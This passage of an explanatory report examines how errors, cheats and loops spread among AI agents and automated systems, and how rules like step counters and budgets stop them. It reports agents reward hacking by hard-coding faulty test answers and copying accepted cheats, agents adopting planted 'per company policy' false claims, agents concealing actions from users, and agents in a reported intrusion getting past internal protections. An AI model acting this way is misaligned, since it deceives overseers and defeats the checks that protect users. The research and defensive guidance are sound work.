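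The agents also saw little besides 48 song titles and the counts, so using the counts as a guide may have been reasonable, and no choice of song was wrong. Herding seems to weaken when agents can examine more of the options themselves. When the researchers let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

### One false statement in a team of agents

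Later agents can correct a false statement, unlike a song. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in teams of three or four agents and recorded how many agents came to rely on it. They built the teams with six widely used frameworks. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents work in sequence. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent, or hub, hands out tasks and collects the results. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read a shared conversation.

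The false statement was a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a new data source. The researchers put it in the system instructions of the agent that started the work. Another agent counted as adopting the notice if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Several of the agent teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

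Placing the notice in the system instructions made agents more likely to accept it, because a model normally treats those instructions as binding. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Bare claims rarely reached the final result in most settings, but claims that appeared authoritative did so much more often. Those with phrases such as "per company policy", or presented as urgent security fixes, reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI.

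Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula much like those for epidemics. Let *sᵢ* be the probability that agent *i* currently holds the false statement. Let β be the chance that a message from an agent that holds it convinces a reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. In the next round, the probability is

(1 − δ)*sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*)(1 − Π(1 − β*sⱼ*)),

where the product Π covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first part is the chance that the agent already held the statement and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the statement and at least one message convinced it.

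While few agents hold the statement, their number changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ each round, which is the gain of the loop. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is 3 for four agents that all read one another, and about 1.73 for a hub that exchanges messages with three others. The statement spreads if βρ is greater than δ. For a team of four in AutoGen, the researchers estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10, so the gain is 1 − 0.10 + 0.26 × 3 = 1.68.

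This condition can miss a cascade without a loop. In a one-way sequence, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the formula predicts no sustained growth. Yet the notice reached 89% of the agents in LangChain, where messages only move forward. An error can reach the end of a short sequence without growth if each agent is very likely to pass it on.

How far an error spreads also depends on which agent it starts in. When the researchers planted the error in LangGraph's hub, it spread to the whole team. When they planted it in one of the other agents, the infection rate was only 9.7%. In CrewAI the figures were 100% and 15.9%. An ordinary worker's error spreads only if the hub adopts it, so the hub can stop it from reaching the rest of the team.

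Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. When someone intervened at the second step, one round of work relied on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth step. This is weak evidence for the argument because the measure counts only work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction succeeded immediately.

### Checking each claim before delivery

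As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that checks messages before other agents receive them. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It delivers the claims that the record supports and sends those that the record contradicts back to their author for rewriting. It limits the number of attempts to prevent a loop.

The three settings differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast setting delivers them with a warning, the balanced one checks only those from influential agents, and the strict one checks them all. The researchers tested each setting in three frameworks and compared the results with those of agents that reviewed their own messages before sending them.

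| Protection | Runs with no false claim in the result | Runs with a usable result and no false claim | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The strict setting raised protection by five percentage points over the fast one but used almost three times as many tokens. Another method, which judged whole messages instead of single claims, kept false claims out of 79% of results, but only 11% of runs ended with a usable result.

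Detecting false claims helped little unless the program also removed them. In a test without any protection, about 2% of runs ended free of the false claim. This rose only to 3% when the program checked claims but could not block them or send them back, even though the checks used more than four times as many tokens.

The remedy slows the spread but does not bring the estimated gain below 1. In LangGraph, the gain fell from 1.65 to 1.12 with the fast setting and to 1.07 with the strict one. At 1.07, the number of agents holding a claim would take about ten rounds to double. The teams had usually finished by then, but a system that runs for weeks would have time for many more rounds.

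The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company may have no such reference for its own changing data, the kind of fact the original notice was about. The remedy was weakest against fake security warnings in LangGraph, where even the strict setting let the false claim through in 23% of runs.

### Why errors shrank in a chain of three models

In the chain experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues, described earlier, the score for unsupported claims instead fell from 0.422 to 0.272. This result probably differs from the one with the planted notice for several reasons.

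One difference between the experiments is the task. The models answered questions on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire, that would have appeared many times in their training data. If one model makes a mistake about chloroplasts, the next has a good chance of recognising it. An outdated notice about a data source is harder to recognise as wrong because it doesn't contradict anything a model learned in training. The agents that received the notice also had their own jobs to do, while the models answering questions only had to improve an answer.

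The two studies also used different measures. Xie and colleagues followed one false statement, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, and an average can fall while individual errors remain. When Jamshidi and colleagues traced claims from one model to the next, the later model corrected 35% of them and weakened the error in another 19%, but 21% stayed wrong and 7% got worse. Another 11% disappeared, which can lower the score without correcting anything.

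Part of the fall in scores may also come from which model went last. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for the third. This implies that GPT-5.3 always began the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always ended the longer ones. If LLaMA-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims than the other models, it would lower the final score even if it ignored the earlier answers.

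Jamshidi and colleagues tried the three models in all six orders. Lower scores are better, and the final scores were 0.263 and 0.271 for chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B and 0.326 and 0.338 for those that ended with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first, so it did about 0.09 better when it could see earlier answers, compared with the 0.15 improvement between the first and last models in the main runs. In one order that began with LLaMA-3-70B, the researchers report that later rewriting made the answer worse, so whether answers improve or get worse along a chain can depend on the order of the models.

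Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with planted errors, which would allow a closer comparison with the false notice, but they report no separate results for those runs.

### Cheating that spreads through accepted work

Agents can also copy a method they have been told not to use. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with 20,111 agents in 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and analysis were fixed in advance. Reward hacking is passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

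The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade code written for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In an invented example, a program should add two numbers, but a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits correct code or reports the test. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2.

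Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures come from teams in which cheats arose by themselves, so they may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents are probably more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, whether or not they see an example, and they would also see more cheats on those problems. Another experiment gives better evidence that the example itself matters, because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Seeing a single cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% for the older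 gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra.

Agents cheated often (44%) even with no example in view. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The sentence did not permit cheating, and the instructions still included the rule against cheating.

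A cheat can spread because the "accepted" label makes it seem permitted or because the code shows how to pass an otherwise impossible test. The results suggest that both matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label had some effect, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway.

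Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record for a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the original conversation.

### Networks of 256 agents

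To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The networks used no labels. On one of the two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

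The planted cheater cannot explain most of the initial 11%, because its six neighbours made up at most 3% of the 191 agents whose behaviour was not fixed in advance. Vaid tested another explanation, that agents may cheat when they see honest teammates fail. With six honest but failing teammates in view, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The rise to 30% may therefore combine copying with many cases where agents began cheating without copying another cheater.

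Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the others in 2%. This gap is less reliable evidence than the results of the experiments with planted records, because who had a cheating neighbour was no longer random after the first round. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' other problem, despite the planted cheater.

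Warnings helped most before the system had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. A similar note in the shared record had almost no effect. In the networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result does not establish a general ranking of developers. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The study also found that agents built on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat, so a capable model may not be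 safe from weaker teammates.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how readily agents copy a cheat in this setting, but not how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work, where most tests are presumably correct and an honest solution passes.

### What decides between growth and decay

An early choice or error spreads when agents adopt it faster than they correct or drop it. Both rates depend on the situation as well as the model. Agents readily adopt a claim or method if it seems authoritative, solves a problem they cannot solve honestly, or reaches them when they have little other information. They correct it more often when they can compare it with something they already know and when correction is part of their task.

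The spread of a claim also depends on how many agents see each message. If each reader has a 20% chance of adopting the claim and passing it on, a message with three new readers leads to 0.6 adoptions on average, and one with ten new readers leads to 2. The larger audience raises the branching number from below 1 to above 1, even though every agent is equally cautious. In a closed group, growth eventually slows because fewer agents are left who haven't seen the claim.

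Instructions can make agents less likely to adopt ideas from other agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that prompt an agent to pass them on. They used an automated search to find versions that spread well in a team of six coding agents. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones, and agents without a task of their own were more susceptible. A brief warning in an agent's system prompt made it almost immune.

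That warning worked far better than a teammate's warning about an accepted cheat. One likely reason is that it came from the operator before the idea reached the agents, whereas the teammate's warning competed with a label that seemed to come from the system. The tasks also differed, since an agent can ignore another's enthusiasm for whales and still finish its work, but the honest agents in the cheating experiments could not pass the test.

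A group of agents can also be at risk even if its members rarely come up with unsafe shortcuts themselves. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often an agent invents an unsafe shortcut from how readily it continues one. In their tests, agents took harmful actions in at most 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers inserted an unsafe plan into the agents' earlier work, the rate was 40% to 95%. The tests covered only whether an agent continues such a plan, and did not show a plan spreading through a whole group.

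A behavior that is rare in any one agent can be likely to appear somewhere in a large group. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of inventing a shortcut, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A test of a single agent would almost certainly miss the shortcut and could not show whether the other 999 would adopt it.

### Effects on people outside the group

These experiments count how many agents adopt a choice, an error or a cheat, but the harm depends on what the agents then do and whom it affects. Each of Vaid's agents worked on a private copy of its task, so cheating didn't damage anyone's software, and the songs had no musicians who could lose sales.

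An experiment that fixes the participants and the number of rounds in advance leaves out how an error affects outsiders and how they react. Suppose the agents of forty cafés wrongly conclude that a bakery has closed. The experiment would record that forty agents adopted the error, but not that the bakery lost forty customers or what it did in response. The owner could phone the cafés and end the error, or the bakery's own agent could email all forty and set off a new round of automatic replies.

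Reported incidents suggest that coordination between agents can affect outsiders. Wu and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate case, agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions on a public wiki. It is unclear from the reports how so many agents came to use the same sites. They may have told one another through an unnoticed channel, received the same information, or found the sites independently.

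## What stopped the loops, and what made them worse

Researchers decide in advance when an experiment ends. Outside the laboratory, a loop continues until a rule, a person or a shortage stops it, or the agents stop on their own.

| Case | What ended the reactions | Did this also fix the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Repricer that undercut its own offer, 2018 | A built-in rule, each seller's minimum price | No, and the first patch failed |
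| Steep fall of the E-mini, 2010 | Probably an automatic five-second pause | No, many individual shares kept falling |
| $23.7 million book, 2011 | A person who reset one price | No, the price began to climb again |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot, 2012 | A person who raised it on a discussion page | Yes, the developer fixed it |
| AWS lease requests, 2025 | Engineers who limited new work and emptied the queues | No, AWS announced changes later |
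| Ash and Flux's relay, 2026 | The agents, which cancelled their scheduled jobs | Yes |
| Large futures order, 2010 | Exhaustion, because no contracts were left to sell | No, the program kept its 9% rule to the end |

People ended many of the well-documented loops, but this partly reflects which loops become known. If a mail server rejects a message after 100 forwarding steps, nobody writes a report about it. The documented cases are therefore poor evidence of how often built-in rules stop loops.

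People seem to have stepped in sooner when the effects hurt someone. RepricerExpress stopped sending one-penny prices after about an hour, during which its customers lost stock. Mathbot and FrescoBot's reverts harmed nobody and went on for two and a half years.

### What each rule needs to know

The café and the bakery from the earlier example could end their growing orders in several ways.

| Stopping rule | In the café's case | What it needs to know | What gets past it |
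|---|---|---|---|
| Mark automatic messages | The bakery doesn't base forecasts on orders labelled "automatic" | Whether a person sent the order | An unlabelled order |
| Count steps | Orders and forecasts carry a counter, and the programs stop at 10 | How many steps came before | A program that drops the counter |
| Refuse to react to one's own output | The café ignores forecasts based on its own orders | Where the forecast came from | A forecast with no record of its origin |
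| Cap the rate or spending | The café buys at most 300 rolls a week | The café's own total | Harm that costs little |
| Pause past a threshold | The café stops if an order is 50% above last week's | What is normal | Growth of 8% a week |

Labels, counters and records of origin work only if everyone who handles the message passes them on. A cap or threshold needs only figures the café already has. But it reacts the same way to a loop and a busy week, so a cap of 300 rolls would also block a genuine order for a street festival.

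### Counting steps in AWS Lambda

AWS's Lambda service, which runs small programs called functions, counts steps to detect loops. In *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande give the example of a function that takes orders from one queue and should put the processed orders in another. Because of a configuration mistake, it puts them back in the first queue, which starts the function again.

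AWS Lambda counts how many times a chain of messages has run the same function and blocks the next run after about 16, according to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*. Each message carries the count in a tracing header. In "Lineage=43e12f0f:5", for example, the first part identifies the function, and the 5 means that the chain has already run it five times. AWS's client library, which functions use to contact other AWS services, raises the number whenever the function sends something on. The check is free and on by default, and since August 2026 it has covered all of AWS's commercial regions (AWS (2026)).

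At one round a second, such a loop ends in about 16 seconds. The counter measures the length of a chain, not the total number of runs. If a faulty function sends two messages each time, the number of runs doubles every round and totals 65,535 after 16 rounds. With three messages, the total exceeds 21 million.

The counter also works only where AWS's own tools pass it on. Lambda can detect loops that go through two of AWS's messaging services, its file storage or its custom event buses, but not loops through the DynamoDB database. It also misses loops when a function uses an outdated client library. If a function sends a request to an outside supplier, and the supplier's program responds with a new request that lacks the header, the count starts again. AWS recommends alarms for unusual activity and spending to catch the loops Lambda misses.

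Even when the check works, the warning email can take up to 3.5 hours to reach the owner, and AWS sends at most one per function every 24 hours. A metric in its monitoring service updates immediately, but only helps if someone is watching it.

The limit can also interrupt wanted work. Lambda often reads messages in batches, and Puthran and colleagues explain that it rejects a whole batch if any message in it has a count above 16, so one looping message can hold up nine good ones in a batch of ten. In AWS re:Post's *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a user who had apparently built a loop on purpose found that it stopped after the 16th round. AWS lets developers switch off the check for functions that are meant to loop.

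### Identifiers on web requests

Content delivery networks (CDNs) answer web requests on behalf of other sites and forward some of them. When a website uses several CDNs, a configuration mistake can make them forward a request in a circle. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019, RFC 8586) defined the CDN-Loop header to prevent this.

Each CDN adds its own identifier to the header line before it forwards a request. If a request arrives already carrying that CDN's identifier, it has come back around, and the CDN can stop it after a single round. The existing Via header could in theory do the same job, but some servers disable features when it is present, so CDNs did not use it to detect loops.

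The method fails if any system in the loop removes the header. Suppose CDN A forwards to B, B to C, and C back to A, and B deletes the header. C and A each add their identifiers, but B deletes both before the request reaches C again. No CDN finds its own identifier, so the loop continues even though two of the three follow the standard. A loop between two autoresponders, by contrast, ends if either program follows the rules.

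Ludin and colleagues therefore specify that CDNs must not let customers change or remove the line. They also warn that anyone can forge it, so attackers might exploit how a CDN reacts to it. A digital signature would make forgery harder, but the standard does not define one.

### GitHub's rule about its own token

GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, prevents loops by checking which credential made a change instead of counting steps. Its users can set up workflows, automated jobs that start when something happens in a project. Suppose a workflow reformats the code whenever someone submits a change. The reformatted code is also a change, so without a safeguard the workflow would start itself again.

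According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, actions that a workflow takes with the access token GITHUB_TOKEN normally start no further workflows, except for two kinds of event that explicitly request a run. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed code change), the resulting runs wait until a person approves them.

The protection doesn't apply if the workflow uses a different token. GitHub's guide suggests a personal or app token for developers who want one workflow to start another, but this also makes accidental loops possible. An AI coding agent that works with a developer's personal token would also bypass the protection. A loop can also start through an outside service. If a workflow notifies a translation company, and the company's program submits new text with its own token, GitHub treats that as an ordinary change and starts the workflow again.

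GitHub does count steps in chains where one workflow's run triggers the next. It allows three levels after the first workflow, according to *Events that trigger workflows*, so in a sequence from A to F, E and F never run. Mail servers allow about 100 steps, and Lambda allows 16. A lower limit stops loops sooner but also cuts off more chains that people wanted.

### Budgets for tokens and for actions

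A spending cap catches loops that lose their markers, but it does not measure harm. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (Pan, 2026) compares a 100-token call that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that changes nothing outside the model.

Pan proposes a separate budget for actions that weights each action by its possible effects. For example, an agent could have 20 points an hour, where an email to a customer uses 1 point and a deletion uses 10. It could then delete at most two records an hour, whereas a budget of a million tokens would allow 10,000 deletions. Someone still has to choose the weights, and even two deletions may be too many.

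A hard stop can itself cause damage. Microsoft describes a spending control that first changes the agent's next call to keep the agent running, for instance by switching to a cheaper model or fixing a broken loop. It blocks further calls only as a last resort, because halting a legitimate job causes the outage that the control was meant to prevent.

AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it nears its budget. Limited to one call a minute at the same price per call, the accounting agent that ran up the $50,000 bill would have spent about $200 in an hour, and its owners would have had more time to notice the damage to their data.

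### Safeguards that removed buyers and servers

Safeguards are automated reactions too, so they can add to the cascade they are meant to stop. On 6 May 2010, the futures exchange and many trading firms both paused in response to the sudden price fall, with opposite effects. The exchange's pause stopped sales as well as purchases, and the price steadied. A firm's pause withdrew only its own offers, while other traders' sell orders kept arriving.

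Suppose 20 firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares, and investors want to sell 5,000. If one firm pauses because of a fault in its own software, the others can still buy 19,000. If all 20 pause because the price has dropped by 5%, nobody is left to buy. The price then drops further, giving each firm a stronger reason to stay out. The pause protects each firm from trading on a false price, but no firm can tell from its own records how many others have the same rule.

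In the AWS outage of 2025, automatic failover likewise took healthy capacity out of service until engineers disabled the failover. Moving traffic away from one faulty data centre is sensible when the others are fine, just as one firm's pause is harmless when the other 19 keep trading. Both safeguards suited a local fault but reacted to a condition that many systems shared.

Safeguards can also start new loops. Lambda can send the messages it rejects to a separate queue for failed work. AWS warns that if a developer connects this queue to the same function, the rejected messages start the function again.

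Retries protect against brief faults, but they multiply when several layers use them. *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, by the developer Velida, recommends a library that by default retries a failed request up to three times. If an AI agent makes the same failing tool call five times, the service receives 20 requests, four for each call. The library's circuit breaker limits this multiplication by temporarily blocking requests once 10% of them have failed within 30 seconds, provided there is enough traffic to trip it.

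### AI agents in charge of repairs

Days after the AWS outage, Constellation Research asked in *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) what would happen when autonomous AI agents amplify a failure. Less than a year later, two engineers disagreed on whether agents should handle such failures themselves.

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, the software developer Boris Tane (2026) argues that companies designed their alarms around the scarcity of human attention. To avoid waking engineers unnecessarily, companies set alarms to go off only when something is clearly wrong, so they miss many early signs. Tane favours using agents, which could run thousands of checks, investigate each problem and fix what they can. They would call a person only when stuck, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea.

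The AWS outage offers some support for the claim about investigation. DynamoDB's engineers had to search through hundreds of alarms to find the cause, and an agent might have read them in seconds.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many problems. A system has to be complex to control many different situations, and agents are, but this complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. Hochstein cites the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish their work. Hochstein expects better models to be harder to predict.

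Hochstein predicts an incident in which agents try to repair a problem they cannot solve and make it worse. People would join only after several failed repairs. They would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

Tane's plan depends on agents recognising that they are stuck and asking for help before they do damage. The evidence is not encouraging, though it comes from older models. The accounting agent kept trying to force its correction, and in half of the unsafe runs that Jha and colleagues recorded, the agent did not tell the user what it had done. Hochstein's scenario, however, is a prediction, and the post cites no outage where it has happened.

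During the AWS outage, engineers had to switch off the programs that normally managed the database's addresses before they could restore those addresses by hand. The programs followed fixed rules and stayed off. An agent with broad access and instructions to restore the service might look for another way to do so, so an off switch should work without the agent's cooperation.

Much of the disagreement is about whether agents should be allowed to act. An agent that only reads logs cannot carry out the failed repairs Hochstein describes. Tane advises beginners to give an agent read access and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using Claude as the first responder to failures in the company's build system. The starter kit Anthropic published for other teams sets up a read-only agent.

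In conference slides, Budichenko (2026) similarly recommends relying on agents to sort alarms and connect evidence, but checking their work when they act by themselves or face a new kind of incident. Budichenko also notes that people tend to approve AI suggestions without examining them, which would weaken the approval step in Tane's plan.

### What the 2025 and 2026 guidance recommends

In December 2025, OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published a list of the top ten security risks for AI agents. The eighth is cascading failures, in which a malfunction in one agent or component sets off a chain of others. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists rapid spread and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions among the symptoms.

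Velida quotes OWASP's ten recommendations and applies them to a personal health-data assistant. The recommendations include quotas, circuit breakers, short-lived access rights, human review of risky outputs and logs that record where each action came from. OWASP also recommends replaying the previous week's agent actions in an isolated copy of the system before loosening the agents' restrictions. Velida's assistant has a circuit breaker and rate limits, but it doesn't record where each action came from. It also has no replay tests, because they would cost too much for a side project.

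Velida estimates that if a data service began refusing requests, the assistant could make 50 calls and spend about $2 without these controls, compared with about one cent with them. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model with each attempt.

SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's summary of the same risk, lists repeated identical intents as a warning sign. A varied exchange like Ash and Flux's might not show that sign. SecureFlag also says automatic repair can turn one bad instruction into a large number of repeated actions.

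Governments have issued similar warnings. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. A passage quoted by the security association ASIS International lists cascading failures as a systemic risk caused by the complexity of these systems. The same month, Singapore's regulator, IMDA, released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* adds that agents working in parallel may compete for resources or take conflicting actions, even if none of them makes an error.

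OWASP's announcement gives little evidence that cascades among agents are already happening. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of them, but none for cascading failures.

Experiments elsewhere support some of the recommendations. Xie and colleagues' claim-checking program kept the false claim out of far more results than self-review did, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulations support longer waits between retries. The evidence for circuit breakers is more mixed, because the pauses in 2010 had opposite effects.

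Removing every loop from a system would also remove the rounds in which agents can correct mistakes. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a study that introduced 15 types of fault, including endless message cycles and floods of messages, into groups of AI agents. Groups that worked in a straight line were extremely vulnerable, while those that went back over their work were resilient, with scores of 79% to 91%. A more capable model did not always help. With a fault called "blind trust", GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, a difference Meiklejohn attributes to GPT-5's strict compliance.

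Replay tests can miss loops between a company's systems and those of its customers and suppliers. The company can usually copy only its own systems, so it has to reuse the replies that the outside systems sent last week. If the updated agent writes a different email, the recording doesn't show how the supplier's program would have answered.

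## What was recorded, and what had to be reconstructed

After a loop has stopped, someone has to work out what happened from whatever records exist. In the cases so far, this took between three days and about seven years, and the most complete records did not always lead to the quickest answers.

### Six kinds of record

| Case | Main record and its holder | Time to a detailed public account | Still unknown or disputed |
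|---|---|---|---|
| NHS mail storm, 2016 | Traffic figures, held by the operator | Reported in 2017 | How many replies were automatic |
| $23.7 million book, 2011 | One biologist's notes of public prices | Two weeks | What started the climb and who reset the price |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | Orders and trades, spread over many exchanges and firms | Nearly five months | How much the large sell order mattered |
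| Xqbot and DarknessBot, 2009–2010 | Wikipedia's public edit history | About seven years | Why some other bots reverted each other |
| AWS outage, 2025 | AWS's internal logs | Three days | How much customers' retries added |
| Ash and Flux's relay, 2026 | Transcripts and logs, held by the researchers | Under a month, then a correction | What the relay cost |

AWS produced its account fastest because it owned all the systems it had to explain, so its engineers could search the logs without asking another company. For the same reason, the account hardly covers customers' systems, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

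Eisen had no logs, but he could watch the two prices while the loop was still running. Someone who first looked at the page after the reset would have seen two ordinary prices. Wikipedia's record was complete and public from the start, yet nobody published an explanation of the Japan redirect until Geiger and Halfaker compared the redirect's history with the article's in 2017. Even then, two research teams drew different conclusions from similar sets of reverts.

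Unlike most other records, mail headers can show which message led to which. If both out-of-office programs filled in the In-Reply-To line and Ana kept the messages, she could trace the last of the 46,000 notices back to her first email. But each header describes a single message, and only NHSmail's operator could count the total traffic in its mail storm.

An agent's transcript often includes the agent's stated reason for an action, though that reason may be wrong. The researchers who ran Ash and Flux had the transcripts, but they still initially published a duration more than 200 times too long.

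### Reconstructing twenty minutes of trading

The most violent part of the 2010 crash lasted about 20 minutes, and the final report came out 147 days later. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, explains why the work was slow. Trades took microseconds, but exchanges and firms had no standard way of recording them, and data collection was not fully automated. A few hours of trading involved thousands of products and hundreds of millions of data points, which staff had to check before analysing.

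*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), the SEC chair's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports more than 17 million share trades between 2 and 3 p.m. More than 19 billion shares changed hands that day, including 10.3 billion in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange. On the key day of the 1987 crash, a little over 600 million shares of NYSE-listed stocks changed hands, and investigators could concentrate on separate transactions in one or two markets.

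CFTC staff found the large futures order quickly because the E-mini trades on a single exchange and they could see which accounts had traded. About 250 firms had handled trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., so the staff began with the ten largest holders on each side of the market. Most of these had both bought and sold, but one had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51. The preliminary report already described that seller.

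Share trading was harder to reconstruct because it took place on many exchanges, which sometimes gave conflicting accounts of events. Shortly before the steep fall, two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca. The rules allow this if an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. NYSE Arca said it had had no system problems that would justify this. Both sides could have been right, since a slow connection between them would delay responses even if the systems at both ends were working properly.

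The managers of exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like ordinary stocks, saw even less of the crash. These funds made up about 70% of the securities whose trades the exchanges cancelled. Yet according to Schapiro, the managers reported no significant problems in running the funds that day. They calculated each fund's value from closing prices, and the market was stable again by 4 p.m., so their reports were accurate but did not include the crash in the funds' own shares.

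Order data can show that a firm withdrew its offers, but not whether its program paused automatically or a person feared the price was wrong, so the staff had to ask. In a statement printed by ThinkAdvisor (2010), Schapiro mentions interviews with market participants as part of the reconstruction. These interviews are the main source for the firms' reasons, but they are weaker evidence than the time stamps because people were explaining their decisions afterwards to their own regulator.

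Even a perfect record of the order of events would not have established the cause. Share prices had closely followed the price of the E-mini, but Schapiro warned that this did not show what had triggered either movement. The final report gave the large sale a central role, and the exchange's owner disputed that the next day.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

During the crash, regulators had no readily available record that combined orders from all the exchanges, according to Gensler (2023), a later SEC chair. Some exchanges kept their own audit trails, which differed in format and completeness. Regulators could also request data from brokers through electronic blue sheets, but these cover only completed trades, so they omit offers that firms withdrew before anyone accepted them, as many did in the crash.

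Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place, 14 years after the crash.

The CAT follows each order from its origin, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. In a hypothetical case, an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A records the order as A17 and passes it to broker B, which records it as B52 and sends an order for 600 shares to one exchange and an order for 400 to another. Each firm reports its own identifiers for the order. The CAT's operator matches the reports and gives the whole history a single number.

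The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records lineage only for an order and the orders that firms create by splitting it or combining it with others. If one broker's order moves the price and another firm's program reacts by selling, the second order starts a new history with a new number, and nothing in the CAT connects the two. Email has the same gap when a reply starts a new set of Received lines.

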